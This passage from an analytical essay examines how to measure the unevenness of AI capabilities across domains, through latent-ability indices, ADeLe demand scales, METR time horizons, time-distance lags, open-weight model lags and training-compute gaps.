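Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. With so little data, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs of the estimation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The stricter one is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The other is that each new release in a model family probably improves on the previous one, although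 the data can outweigh this assumption. The stricter assumption alone still left two solutions, but with both, all the runs produced the same four axes.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version did, so the extra abilities describe something real in the data. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table shows where the best AI models stood at the end of August 2026 in most of the runs.

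| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics | probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every group, with probabilities of 85% to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | reaching the level of skilled generalists |
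| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | apparently below people, but untested |

The result for science partly reflects the tests' emphasis on broad recall. On one chemistry benchmark, experts with a PhD in the field score 43% and the best model scores 81%, because the questions cover more of chemistry than one person usually remembers. The apparent human lead on the older tests is an artefact. No frontier model has taken the benchmarks that define this axis most purely, so the estimates for recent models come from the statistical model's assumptions. Including this axis in a measure of spread would add a gap that nobody has observed.

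Four of the ten runs produced a different solution, with the same axes but different positions for people. On average, the human groups were 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher in fluid intelligence, with little change in science. In these runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence and about to overtake every human group in agentic work. The two solutions therefore imply different levels of unevenness in AI relative to people, but they fit the scores equally well, so there is no basis in the scores for preferring either one.

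### Why separate axes need a shared anchor

The four axes can show that a model's profile has several dimensions, but not how far apart its abilities are, because each axis has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Doubling every model's position on one axis and halving the benchmarks' weights for that axis leaves every predicted score unchanged, but changes the gap between a model's position on that axis and its positions on the others.

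The human groups can provide a common anchor because the same groups appear on every axis. An invented example with two axes shows how this works.

| | Science axis | Puzzle axis |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | −1 | 0 |
| Expert | 1 | 4 |
| Top performer | 7 | 5 |
| Best AI, earlier date | 0 | −2 |
| Best AI, later date | 3 | 1 |

In each axis's own units, AI is 2 units higher in science than in puzzles at both dates, but this comparison is meaningless. If we set the average person to 0 and the expert to 1 on each axis, AI rises from 0.5 to 2 in science and from −0.5 to 0.25 in puzzles, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.75. If we keep the average person at 0 but set the top performer to 1, AI rises from 0.13 to 0.5 in science and from −0.4 to 0.2 in puzzles, so the gap shrinks from 0.53 to 0.3.

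An anchor therefore gives the spread a meaning, but that meaning depends on which people define the unit. In the example, top performers are far ahead of experts in science but only slightly ahead in puzzles, so neither unit represents the same amount of ability on both axes. The anchor's position also has to be reliable. In the real four-axis index, the human positions for agentic work are based on a handful of measurements, and the two solutions place them almost 3 units apart.

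### ADeLe's demand scales

All these methods infer abilities from differences among test-takers. In an essay arguing for its own method, ADeLe Team points out that these methods can't detect an ability that every model has or one that every model lacks, because neither explains why one model scores higher than another. This is a serious weakness for measuring unevenness. If every model were equally bad at storing long-term memories, for example, the analysis would produce no axis for memory, although it might be the largest gap in the profile. The scale also shifts whenever researchers add new models or benchmarks to the fit.

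ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", instead starts with the demands of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues posted it in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They defined 18 kinds of demand in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. A written rubric for each describes levels of increasing demand, and annotators use it to rate every question. Charting a model's success rate at each level then shows where it begins to fail, which indicates its ability on that scale. A question's level doesn't depend on which models have attempted it, so adding a stronger model doesn't move the scale.

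The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. A test labeled as a reasoning test may depend mostly on knowledge, and comparing domains by benchmark name would not show this.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's profile predicts which new questions it will answer correctly. They measured the probability that a question the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across 15 models, this probability ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task the predictor had not seen. The profiles therefore contain information about the models, though the most advanced model tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now old.

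The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to call language models jagged while attributing only one to three underlying abilities to them. This claim is too strong, because a single ability can account for all the differences between models even if every model is much worse at computer use than at mathematics, as long as the models rank in the same order in both. But the argument does give a reason to define the domains before looking at the scores.

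Rubrics make domains comparable only if their levels stand for equal difficulty on each scale. Otherwise, a model that reaches level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in chemistry is not necessarily stronger in reasoning. The experts who write the rubrics have to judge whether the levels match across domains, and whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. They can't confirm either judgment from the models' answers. Within a single scale, though, the order of the levels is enough to show whether a model has reached more demanding tasks.

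One of the 18 scales, volume, has a more natural unit than the others because it represents how long a task would take a person. An hour is the same length in every domain, but we can't assume the same consistency for a level on a rubric or a unit of estimated ability. Zhou and colleagues also found volume very good at predicting whether models succeed.

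## Can human working time serve as a common unit?

Rating tasks by how long they take people puts two hours of programming and two minutes of clicking through a spreadsheet on the same scale. The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes the hope that this approach could measure roughly any model on roughly any task in common units. METR introduced the measure for software in March 2025 and extended it to other domains that July. But converting a benchmark score into hours requires assumptions that can change the estimated gap between two domains by a large factor.

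### From task times to a horizon

METR uses the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of a task's human time in place of its estimated difficulty. If t is the human time and h is the AI model's time horizon, the probability of success is

P = σ(α(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The formula gives 50% when t equals h, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR fits h and the slope α separately for each AI model. On METR's own tasks α averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour should complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For it to complete 80% of tasks, they would have to be about 12 minutes long.

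The human times come mostly from paid contractors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals who get the same instructions as the AI and have no prior knowledge of the project. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They report that there were about four human attempts per task, and that 29% of tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement.

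A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

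Human times also make it possible to separate a test's slope from the speed of progress, which could not be done with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. When task lengths are known, the slope can be estimated from how steeply a single model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the slope on a mathematics test is 0.6, a rise of 2 in the log-odds means that the horizon doubled 3.3 times. This calculation does not require assuming that all domains improved at the same speed.

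### METR's cross-domain study

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, uses nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take people. METR ran almost no new tests. When a benchmark reported results for separate groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated the horizon and the slope together. When a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average success matched that score. METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

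| Domain | Data | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, practice AIME contests, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (about 3 for AIME) |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | separate method | about 20 months |

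LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems, and WebArena consists of tasks on websites. For Tesla, METR used drivers' reports of how far the car goes before a person takes over. If takeovers come at a constant rate and average k minutes apart, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% when t is about 0.69k.

In the study, the horizons for computer use and software were doubling at similar rates, so computer use did not appear to be catching up or falling further behind. The self-driving horizon, measured using Tesla data, doubled only 0.6 times a year, against about three times for software, so the ratio of software's horizon to self-driving's grows about fivefold every year. But Tesla is a poor stand-in for the frontier of self-driving. METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead. Tesla owners may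 also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It warns that each benchmark's result is noisy and that benchmarks may favour domains where progress is fast. Gaps in the data can also exaggerate growth. The LiveCodeBench data, for example, begin with Claude 3 Haiku. The larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher, and a low starting score makes later growth look steeper.

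### How much depends on the assumed slope

Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 4 minutes whatever the slope, but at other scores the horizon depends heavily on the slope we assume. If AI scores 80% on this test in one domain and 20% on a test with the same task lengths in another, the gap between the two horizons also depends heavily on that assumption.

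| Slope | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 20% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 116 minutes | 8 seconds | about 840 |
| 0.6 | 27 minutes | 35 seconds | about 47 |
| 1.2 | 16 minutes | 1 minute | about 16 |

The same pair of scores can therefore put the domains 16-fold or 840-fold apart. When the slope is shallow, success hardly depends on task length, so the curve crosses 50% only at lengths far beyond the longest task or far below the shortest.

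Slopes differ this much in practice. On LiveCodeBench the slope is well above 0.6, and METR found that assuming 0.6 made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini look much longer than it was. Only overall scores were available for OSWorld, so its slope is a guess, and the estimate that computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter depends on that guess. METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, where the result was within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%. This is only weak evidence that the shortcut works in other domains, because the value of 0.6 came from the same suite. METR put task-by-task data for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of future experiments.

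Under this assumption, a difference in slope can also again be mistaken for a difference in speed. If all the tasks on a test are equally long and the log-odds of success rise by 1 a year, the horizon doubles 1.7 times a year with a slope of 0.6, but 3.3 times with a slope of 0.3. The similar doubling times for software and computer use are therefore less reliable than they look.

### Whose minutes?

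The human times in the cross-domain study come from very different people. For the MATH benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he used his own times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. The AIME times are for a contestant who would solve about 10 of the 15 problems. The OSWorld times are based on the length of recorded demonstrations, and the times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code.

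METR also lengthened some times to account for human failures. The adjusted time is roughly the time for one attempt divided by the success rate, which is how long a succession of people would take to get one success. OSWorld's times grow by 38%, because testers completed only 72.36% of the tasks. The time for the last AIME problem, which has an assumed success rate of 10%, grows about tenfold. METR didn't adjust the times for its own software tasks, because contractors often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI.

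Familiarity with the work matters even more than these adjustments. Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's own engineers did some of its code maintenance tasks about ten times faster than outside contractors. If the times come from newcomers in one domain and insiders in another, a 50-fold difference in horizons could really be 5-fold or 500-fold.

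A constant error of this kind does not change the trend. Multiplying all of one domain's task times by ten multiplies its horizon by ten at every date, so the ratio between two domains still grows or shrinks as before. In METR's software data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task length, however, could make the doubling time wrong. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

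### Domains that have no horizon

A horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the length of a task changed the odds of failure by less than 28% (a slope below 0.25).

This excluded video understanding. On the video question benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't show that the model had mastered video. One problem is that a video's length doesn't measure human working time, because a person can skip to the relevant part. So METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs. Doubling the length needed lowered the success rate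 by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more reasoning steps than questions about short ones.

Price didn't work as a substitute for time either. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs and the fees clients paid for them. A higher fee should usually mean more hours of work, but OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs. METR has no explanation for this, and recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or money earned instead of a "task value horizon".

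These exclusions are right for the method, but they mean that any spread of horizons covers only selected domains. It is uncertain how many other domains would qualify. Unlike the ADeLe project, Mertens and colleagues (2026), cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The benchmarks also cover little of the short end of the scale. In a later note on the method's limits, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, and the benchmarks contain little of what nurses or managers do.

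### Minutes or doublings

Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and the software horizon doubles every four months. The table shows what happens if the computer-use horizon doubles at the same rate, and if it doubles every three months instead.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 min | 800 min | 6,400 min |
| **Computer use, doubling every 4 months** | 2 min | 16 min | 128 min |
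| Gap in minutes | 98 | 784 | 6,272 |
| Gap in doublings | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| **Computer use, doubling every 3 months** | 2 min | 32 min | 512 min |
| Gap in minutes | 98 | 768 | 5,888 |
| Gap in doublings | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With equal doubling times, software's horizon stays 50 times as long as computer use's, while the gap in minutes grows 64-fold in two years. In the second case, computer use's horizon grows proportionally a third faster, so the gap in doublings shrinks from the start. The gap in minutes starts to shrink only when computer use gains more minutes per month than software does, which happens once software's horizon is no more than a third longer. That takes about 5.2 years, and computer use draws level after 5.6, so the gap in minutes grows for nearly the whole period.

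As with percentage scores, taking the logarithm can reverse the conclusion. The coefficient of variation is valid here because time has a true zero. It stays at 0.96 in the first case and falls in the second, which agrees with the spread measured in doublings.

The best argument for minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour, so completing a task twice as long might be worth twice as much. But a horizon is a limit on task length, and the amount of work below that limit depends on the job. If few computer-use tasks take longer than an hour, raising the horizon from ten hours to a hundred adds almost no work that AI can do. METR says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

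Lewis argues for counting in doublings, reasoning that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. A child working out a multiplication might take many times as long as an adult who remembers the answer, and the adult might need weeks for an exam question that a doctoral student solves in an hour. Few people would call the doctoral student thousands of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who model how long people take on test questions also commonly assume that a difference in ability multiplies the time instead of adding to it. If so, each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in ability, and the exponential curve reflects how people slow down on hard tasks as much as how AI improves.

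Measuring in minutes also gives odd results for AI's own history. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. In minutes, that one update was a larger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis grants that this is not conclusive by itself, because intuition may compress real differences in ability the way the ear compresses loudness. Still, doublings are the better default for comparing capability across domains. They are also more practical, because constant errors in the human times don't affect the trend.

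Doublings of the time horizon need not reflect equal improvements, however. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a straight line. For METR's software tasks, the resulting curve is close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

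Other domains may also have flat stretches, at different task lengths. While AI performance in a domain crossed one, it would seem to gain nearly four doublings relative to the other domains with little real improvement. On a steep stretch, it would seem to stall. Detecting this requires results for individual tasks in each domain, which much of the cross-domain study lacked.

### When the tasks run out

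Software horizons have since outgrown the tasks METR used to measure them. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, and most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

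The larger suite was nearly exhausted within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings for a single model in the domain with the best data. By comparison, a 50-fold difference between domains is 5.6 doublings. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

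Few failures remain at this level, so the fitted curve depends heavily on its assumed shape. According to Lewis, if Opus 4.6 had solved all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon would have been about 25% shorter, because the curve would have been steeper and fallen to 50% success at a shorter task length.

The 16-hour limit also caps the measurement for software but not for computer use, so the measured ratio between them could shrink only because the computer-use figure can still rise.

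In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR now uses tasks estimated to take people much longer, along with open-ended tasks that a script can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

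The weakness on open-ended work suggests that much of the unevenness lies within domains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, extrapolating beyond the range that METR can measure, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But if they are even roughly right, the gap in horizons between tidy and messy versions of technical work is almost as large as the gap between software and computer use was in 2025.

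METR rates the quality of models' work on the evaluation-design task against a bar instead of estimating a horizon. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show that models improved at designing evaluations, but because they are ordinal, the size of that improvement can't be compared with the horizon doublings in software over the same year.

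## How many years, or how much training compute, is one domain behind another?

A rating such as "borderline above the bar" doesn't show how far a model has come, but we can record the date when models first reached it. If models reached the bar for designing evaluations in late 2026 and a comparable bar for routine programming two years earlier, then evaluation design is two years behind programming, however far apart the ratings are. These lags can be compared across domains because a month, like an hour, is the same length in every domain.

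### Time distance

The lag between two domains is the time between the dates at which they reached a matched milestone. Let s(t) be a domain's frontier score at date t, and L the milestone on that domain's test. The crossing date T is the first date at which s(t) is at least L. The lag of computer use (C) behind mathematics (M) is

lag = T_C − T_M

The economist Pavle Sicherl has used this measure, which he calls "time distance", since the 1970s, mostly to compare countries. *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU* (Sicherl, 2013) shows how different it can look from an ordinary gap. In 2010, women in the European Union could expect to live 5.9 years longer than men, a difference of less than 8%. But women had reached the men's 2010 level in 1983, so men were 27 years behind. Women had needed 4.6 years on average to gain each extra year of life expectancy, so gaining 5.9 years took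 them about 27.

Years also make it possible to compare indicators that have no other unit in common. *Distance in time between transition economies and the European Union* (Sicherl, 1999) compared Slovenia with Ireland, Portugal and Greece on a range of indicators. In 1995, Slovenia was behind in 13 cases, but never by more than ten years. A profile of AI across domains would look similar if it were measured in units of time. However, Slovenia and Ireland report the same indicators, so their levels can be compared directly, while mathematics and computer use have different tests, so someone has to decide which scores match.

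### What rescaling can't change

A lag depends on when each domain's score reaches a level L, not on the distances between scores. If f is any function that rises whenever the score rises, then s(t) is at least L exactly when f(s(t)) is at least f(L), so applying f to both domains leaves the crossing dates and the lag unchanged. The log-odds and the powers that gave conflicting answers about the size of the gap are functions of this kind, so they all give the same lag.

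If each test has its own rescaling, the result depends on how the evaluator chose the milestones. A rule such as "60% on both tests" fails, because 60% becomes one number on the first test and a different number on the second. A milestone such as the median person survives, because rescaling doesn't change human percentiles. (The mean doesn't have this property, since stretching one end of the scale moves it relative to the individual scores.)

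The remaining difficulty in comparing two tests is deciding which level of performance on one matches which level on the other. Suppose AI passed the typical adult in mathematics in 2022 and in computer use in 2026, and passed the best specialists in both in 2026. Computer use is four years behind if we compare when AI passed the typical adult, but not behind at all if we compare when it passed the best specialists. This could easily happen if people's abilities vary much more in mathematics than in computer use, and no property of the AI systems determines which milestone we should use.

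Even a small change in the milestone can greatly change the lag. In Sicherl's data, Danish women reached a life expectancy of 77 in 1976, two years behind the average of the world's ten best countries. They reached 78 only in 1995, 18 years behind. Their life expectancy had stalled just above 77, and the lag at 77 alone would not reveal this. Evaluators should therefore calculate the lag at several milestones.

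In the running example, mathematics rises from 60% to 95% and computer use from 20% to 60%. Suppose the two dates are two years apart and each domain had only just reached its score on each date. Computer use then reaches 60% two years after mathematics did, so the final lag is two years. The lag at the earlier date is the time since mathematics reached 20%, which can't be calculated from the four scores. If mathematics reached 20% one year before the earlier date, the lag grew from one year to two, but if it did so three years before, the lag shrank from three years to two.

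Mathematics' final score of 95% doesn't affect this calculation. Computer use would still be two years behind if mathematics had ended at 65% or 99%. Recent progress in the leading domain affects the lag only later, when the other domain has to reach the same levels. The lag is therefore a poor way to check whether mathematics has recently pulled away from the other domains.

The lag also depends on the assumption that 60% represents the same level of ability on both tests. After correcting for guessing and faulty questions, with the useful ranges assumed earlier, 60% in computer use corresponds to about 71% in mathematics. If the mathematics score rose in a straight line, it reached 71% about eight months after it reached 60%, so the lag is 16 months instead of 24. The starting lag is even less reliable, because its 20% milestone is below the guessing score on the mathematics test and so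 doesn't indicate any ability.

Epoch AI's domain indices can't be used to match capability levels across domains either. They all rise at about the same overall rate, so long-run lags between them would be near zero because of how the indices are built.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most published estimates of lags in AI compare groups of models instead of domains. They usually measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Both groups take the same tests, so their milestones are the same.

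Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar figure from its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

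*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in overall capability. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

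Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days, although neither Kimi's score nor the date of the matching closed model changed. A lag measured up to today grows by a day every day until the lagging side improves, and then it drops. To compare lags over time, evaluators should measure the lag on the day a new best score appears, or average it over a long period.

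The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on the same 17 benchmarks. It finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

At most, these figures suggest that the lead of closed models over open ones varies by domain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as about seven months behind in visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and about four months behind on the general index. None of the figures shows how far cybersecurity is behind mathematics, because AI as a whole could still be strongest in a domain where open models trail by seven months.

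### A constant gap can be a growing lag

The gap in scores is how much better AI is in one domain today, and the lag is how long the other domain takes to reach the same level. When progress is steady, the lag in years is the gap divided by the leading domain's annual gain. If the leader gains 20 points a year and the other domain stays 10 points below it, the lag is six months. If both then slow to 5 points a year, the gap remains 10 points, but the lag eventually rises to two years.

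Since 2024, AI progress has probably sped up more often than it has slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that, on three of the four measures it examined, the trend for reasoning models is two to three times as fast as for earlier models. If two domains both sped up by that much and the gap between them held steady, the lag would have fallen by half or more. A shorter lag in 2026 than in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that domains have become more alike.

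Dividing a gap by the frontier's yearly rate of improvement converts it into time without looking up any crossing dates. For example, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which makes the gap about four months. But the frontier advances in jumps, and actual dates can differ a good deal from the trend, so it is better to use the dates where they exist. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 index points and an average lag of four months between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the recent trend as 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

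For time horizons, the conversion multiplies the number of doublings between two domains by the leader's doubling time:

lag = log₂(ratio of horizons) × doubling time

A 50-fold ratio is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the lag is about 23 months, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind in March 2025.

The doubling time in this formula has to be the leader's from the period when its horizon was rising from the other domain's present level. METR's long-run doubling time for software was seven months, but it may have shortened to four months in 2024. The lag in March 2025 was about 28 months if the change came at the start of 2024, or more than three years if the horizon had doubled every seven months throughout.

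The time a lagging domain needs to reach the leader's present level is a separate question, and depends on how fast the lagging domain improves. If computer-use horizons double every three months, they will take about 17 months to close a 50-fold gap with software's present level, and software will have improved further by then.

Converting a ratio to months makes errors in it look smaller. The same pair of scores gave ratios from 16 to 840, depending on the assumed slope. At four months per doubling, this becomes a lag of 16 to 39 months. The conversion takes the logarithm of the ratio, which narrows the range without adding any information.

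### Domains that have not reached the milestone

Some domains have no crossing date yet. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the event will happen after the records end, if at all. The invented example below uses the median adult as the milestone and December 2026 as the final date.

| Domain | Crossing date | Lag behind mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | January 2023 | 0 |
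| Software | July 2024 | 18 months |
| Computer use | January 2026 | 36 months |
| Household robotics | not yet | more than 47 months |

Leaving robotics out would be the worst solution, because it removes the domain that is furthest behind and makes AI capabilities look more even than they are. The other three domains lag by 18 months on average. Entering 47 months for robotics raises the average to 25 months, but this is only a lower bound, and it will rise next year even if robotics makes no progress.

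The median lag of the four domains is 27 months no matter how long robotics takes, because robotics is certain to have the largest lag. The median is usable as long as fewer than half the domains are censored, meaning that they have not yet arrived. As with scores, the median does not show how extreme the weakest domain is, so a report should also state how many domains are censored and how long they have been behind.

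Lags can also be censored at the start of the data. In some EU countries, women had reached the men's recent life expectancy before Sicherl's data begin in 1960, so he reports those lags as more than 50 years. The same problem arises in AI with skills that models had already mastered when someone first wrote a test for them.

Using a lower milestone that every domain has passed avoids the gaps in the table, but it measures an older and easier stage of progress, and the domains may have spread out since. One can also project when a domain will cross a milestone, as researchers have done with the four-ability version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but these forecasts shouldn't be averaged with observed dates.

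### Measuring the gap in training compute

Two years of progress in the early 2020s may not equal two years of progress now. An alternative is to measure how much more training compute one domain needs than another to reach the milestone. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The method starts by fitting a curve for each domain, usually a straight line between the log-odds of success and the logarithm of compute:

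log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Reaching a milestone with log-odds m requires compute of 10 to the power (m − a)/b. The next table uses invented scores and a 50% milestone, so m is 0.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27% | 73% | 95% | 10^24.5 |
| Computer use | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10^26 |

Computer use needs about 32 times as much compute as mathematics, or 1.5 factors of ten more. The gap is the same at every milestone because, in this example, the log-odds rise by 2 per factor of ten in both domains. If the rates differed, the gap would depend on the milestone. For example, if each factor of ten beyond 10^26 FLOP added only 1 to the log-odds in computer use, a score of 88% would need 10^28 FLOP there and 10^25.5 in mathematics, a gap of 2.5 factors of ten.

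The choice of log-odds has little effect on estimates between two nearby data points but a large effect on estimates beyond the last one. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary of known runs, so an estimated requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP is far outside the data. An alternative that requires no curve is to record the least compute with which any model has reached each milestone. Like a crossing date, that figure stays the same however the scores are rescaled.

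### Converting between years and compute

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold (0.7 factors of ten) a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Developers have also learned to get the same performance from less compute, but the rate of this improvement in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain.

By several estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that figure from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two other estimates and gets halving times of 6 to 8 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold a year or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by nearly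 a factor of ten. The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute used to reach each capability level over time and averages the trends with subjective weights.

Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra hardware. The table converts the 23-month lag into compute and the invented 32-fold gap into time.

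| Efficiency gain per year | Combined growth per year | 23-month lag as compute | 32-fold gap as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5× | 22-fold | 26 months |
| 3× | 15× | 180-fold | 15 months |
| 10× | 50× | 1,800-fold | 11 months |
| 60× | 300× | 56,000-fold | 7 months |

The lag could therefore represent 180 or 56,000 times as much effective compute, depending on which estimate is used. It makes more sense to report lags in months and compute gaps in factors of ten, and to convert between them only when a decision requires it.

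The two growth rates are also not independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some inventions, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the training run. Some of the measured efficiency gains may therefore come from a few old ideas saving more compute as training runs grow, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. If training runs stopped growing, measured efficiency gains would slow too.

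Slower growth in training compute could affect forecasts of when one domain will catch up with another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute is growing about fivefold. Training compute can outgrow capacity for a while if companies train on a larger share of their chips or run them for longer, but not indefinitely. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, with no gain in efficiency, closing a 32-fold gap would take 45 months instead of 26.

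### Hidden compute, targeted training and time to think

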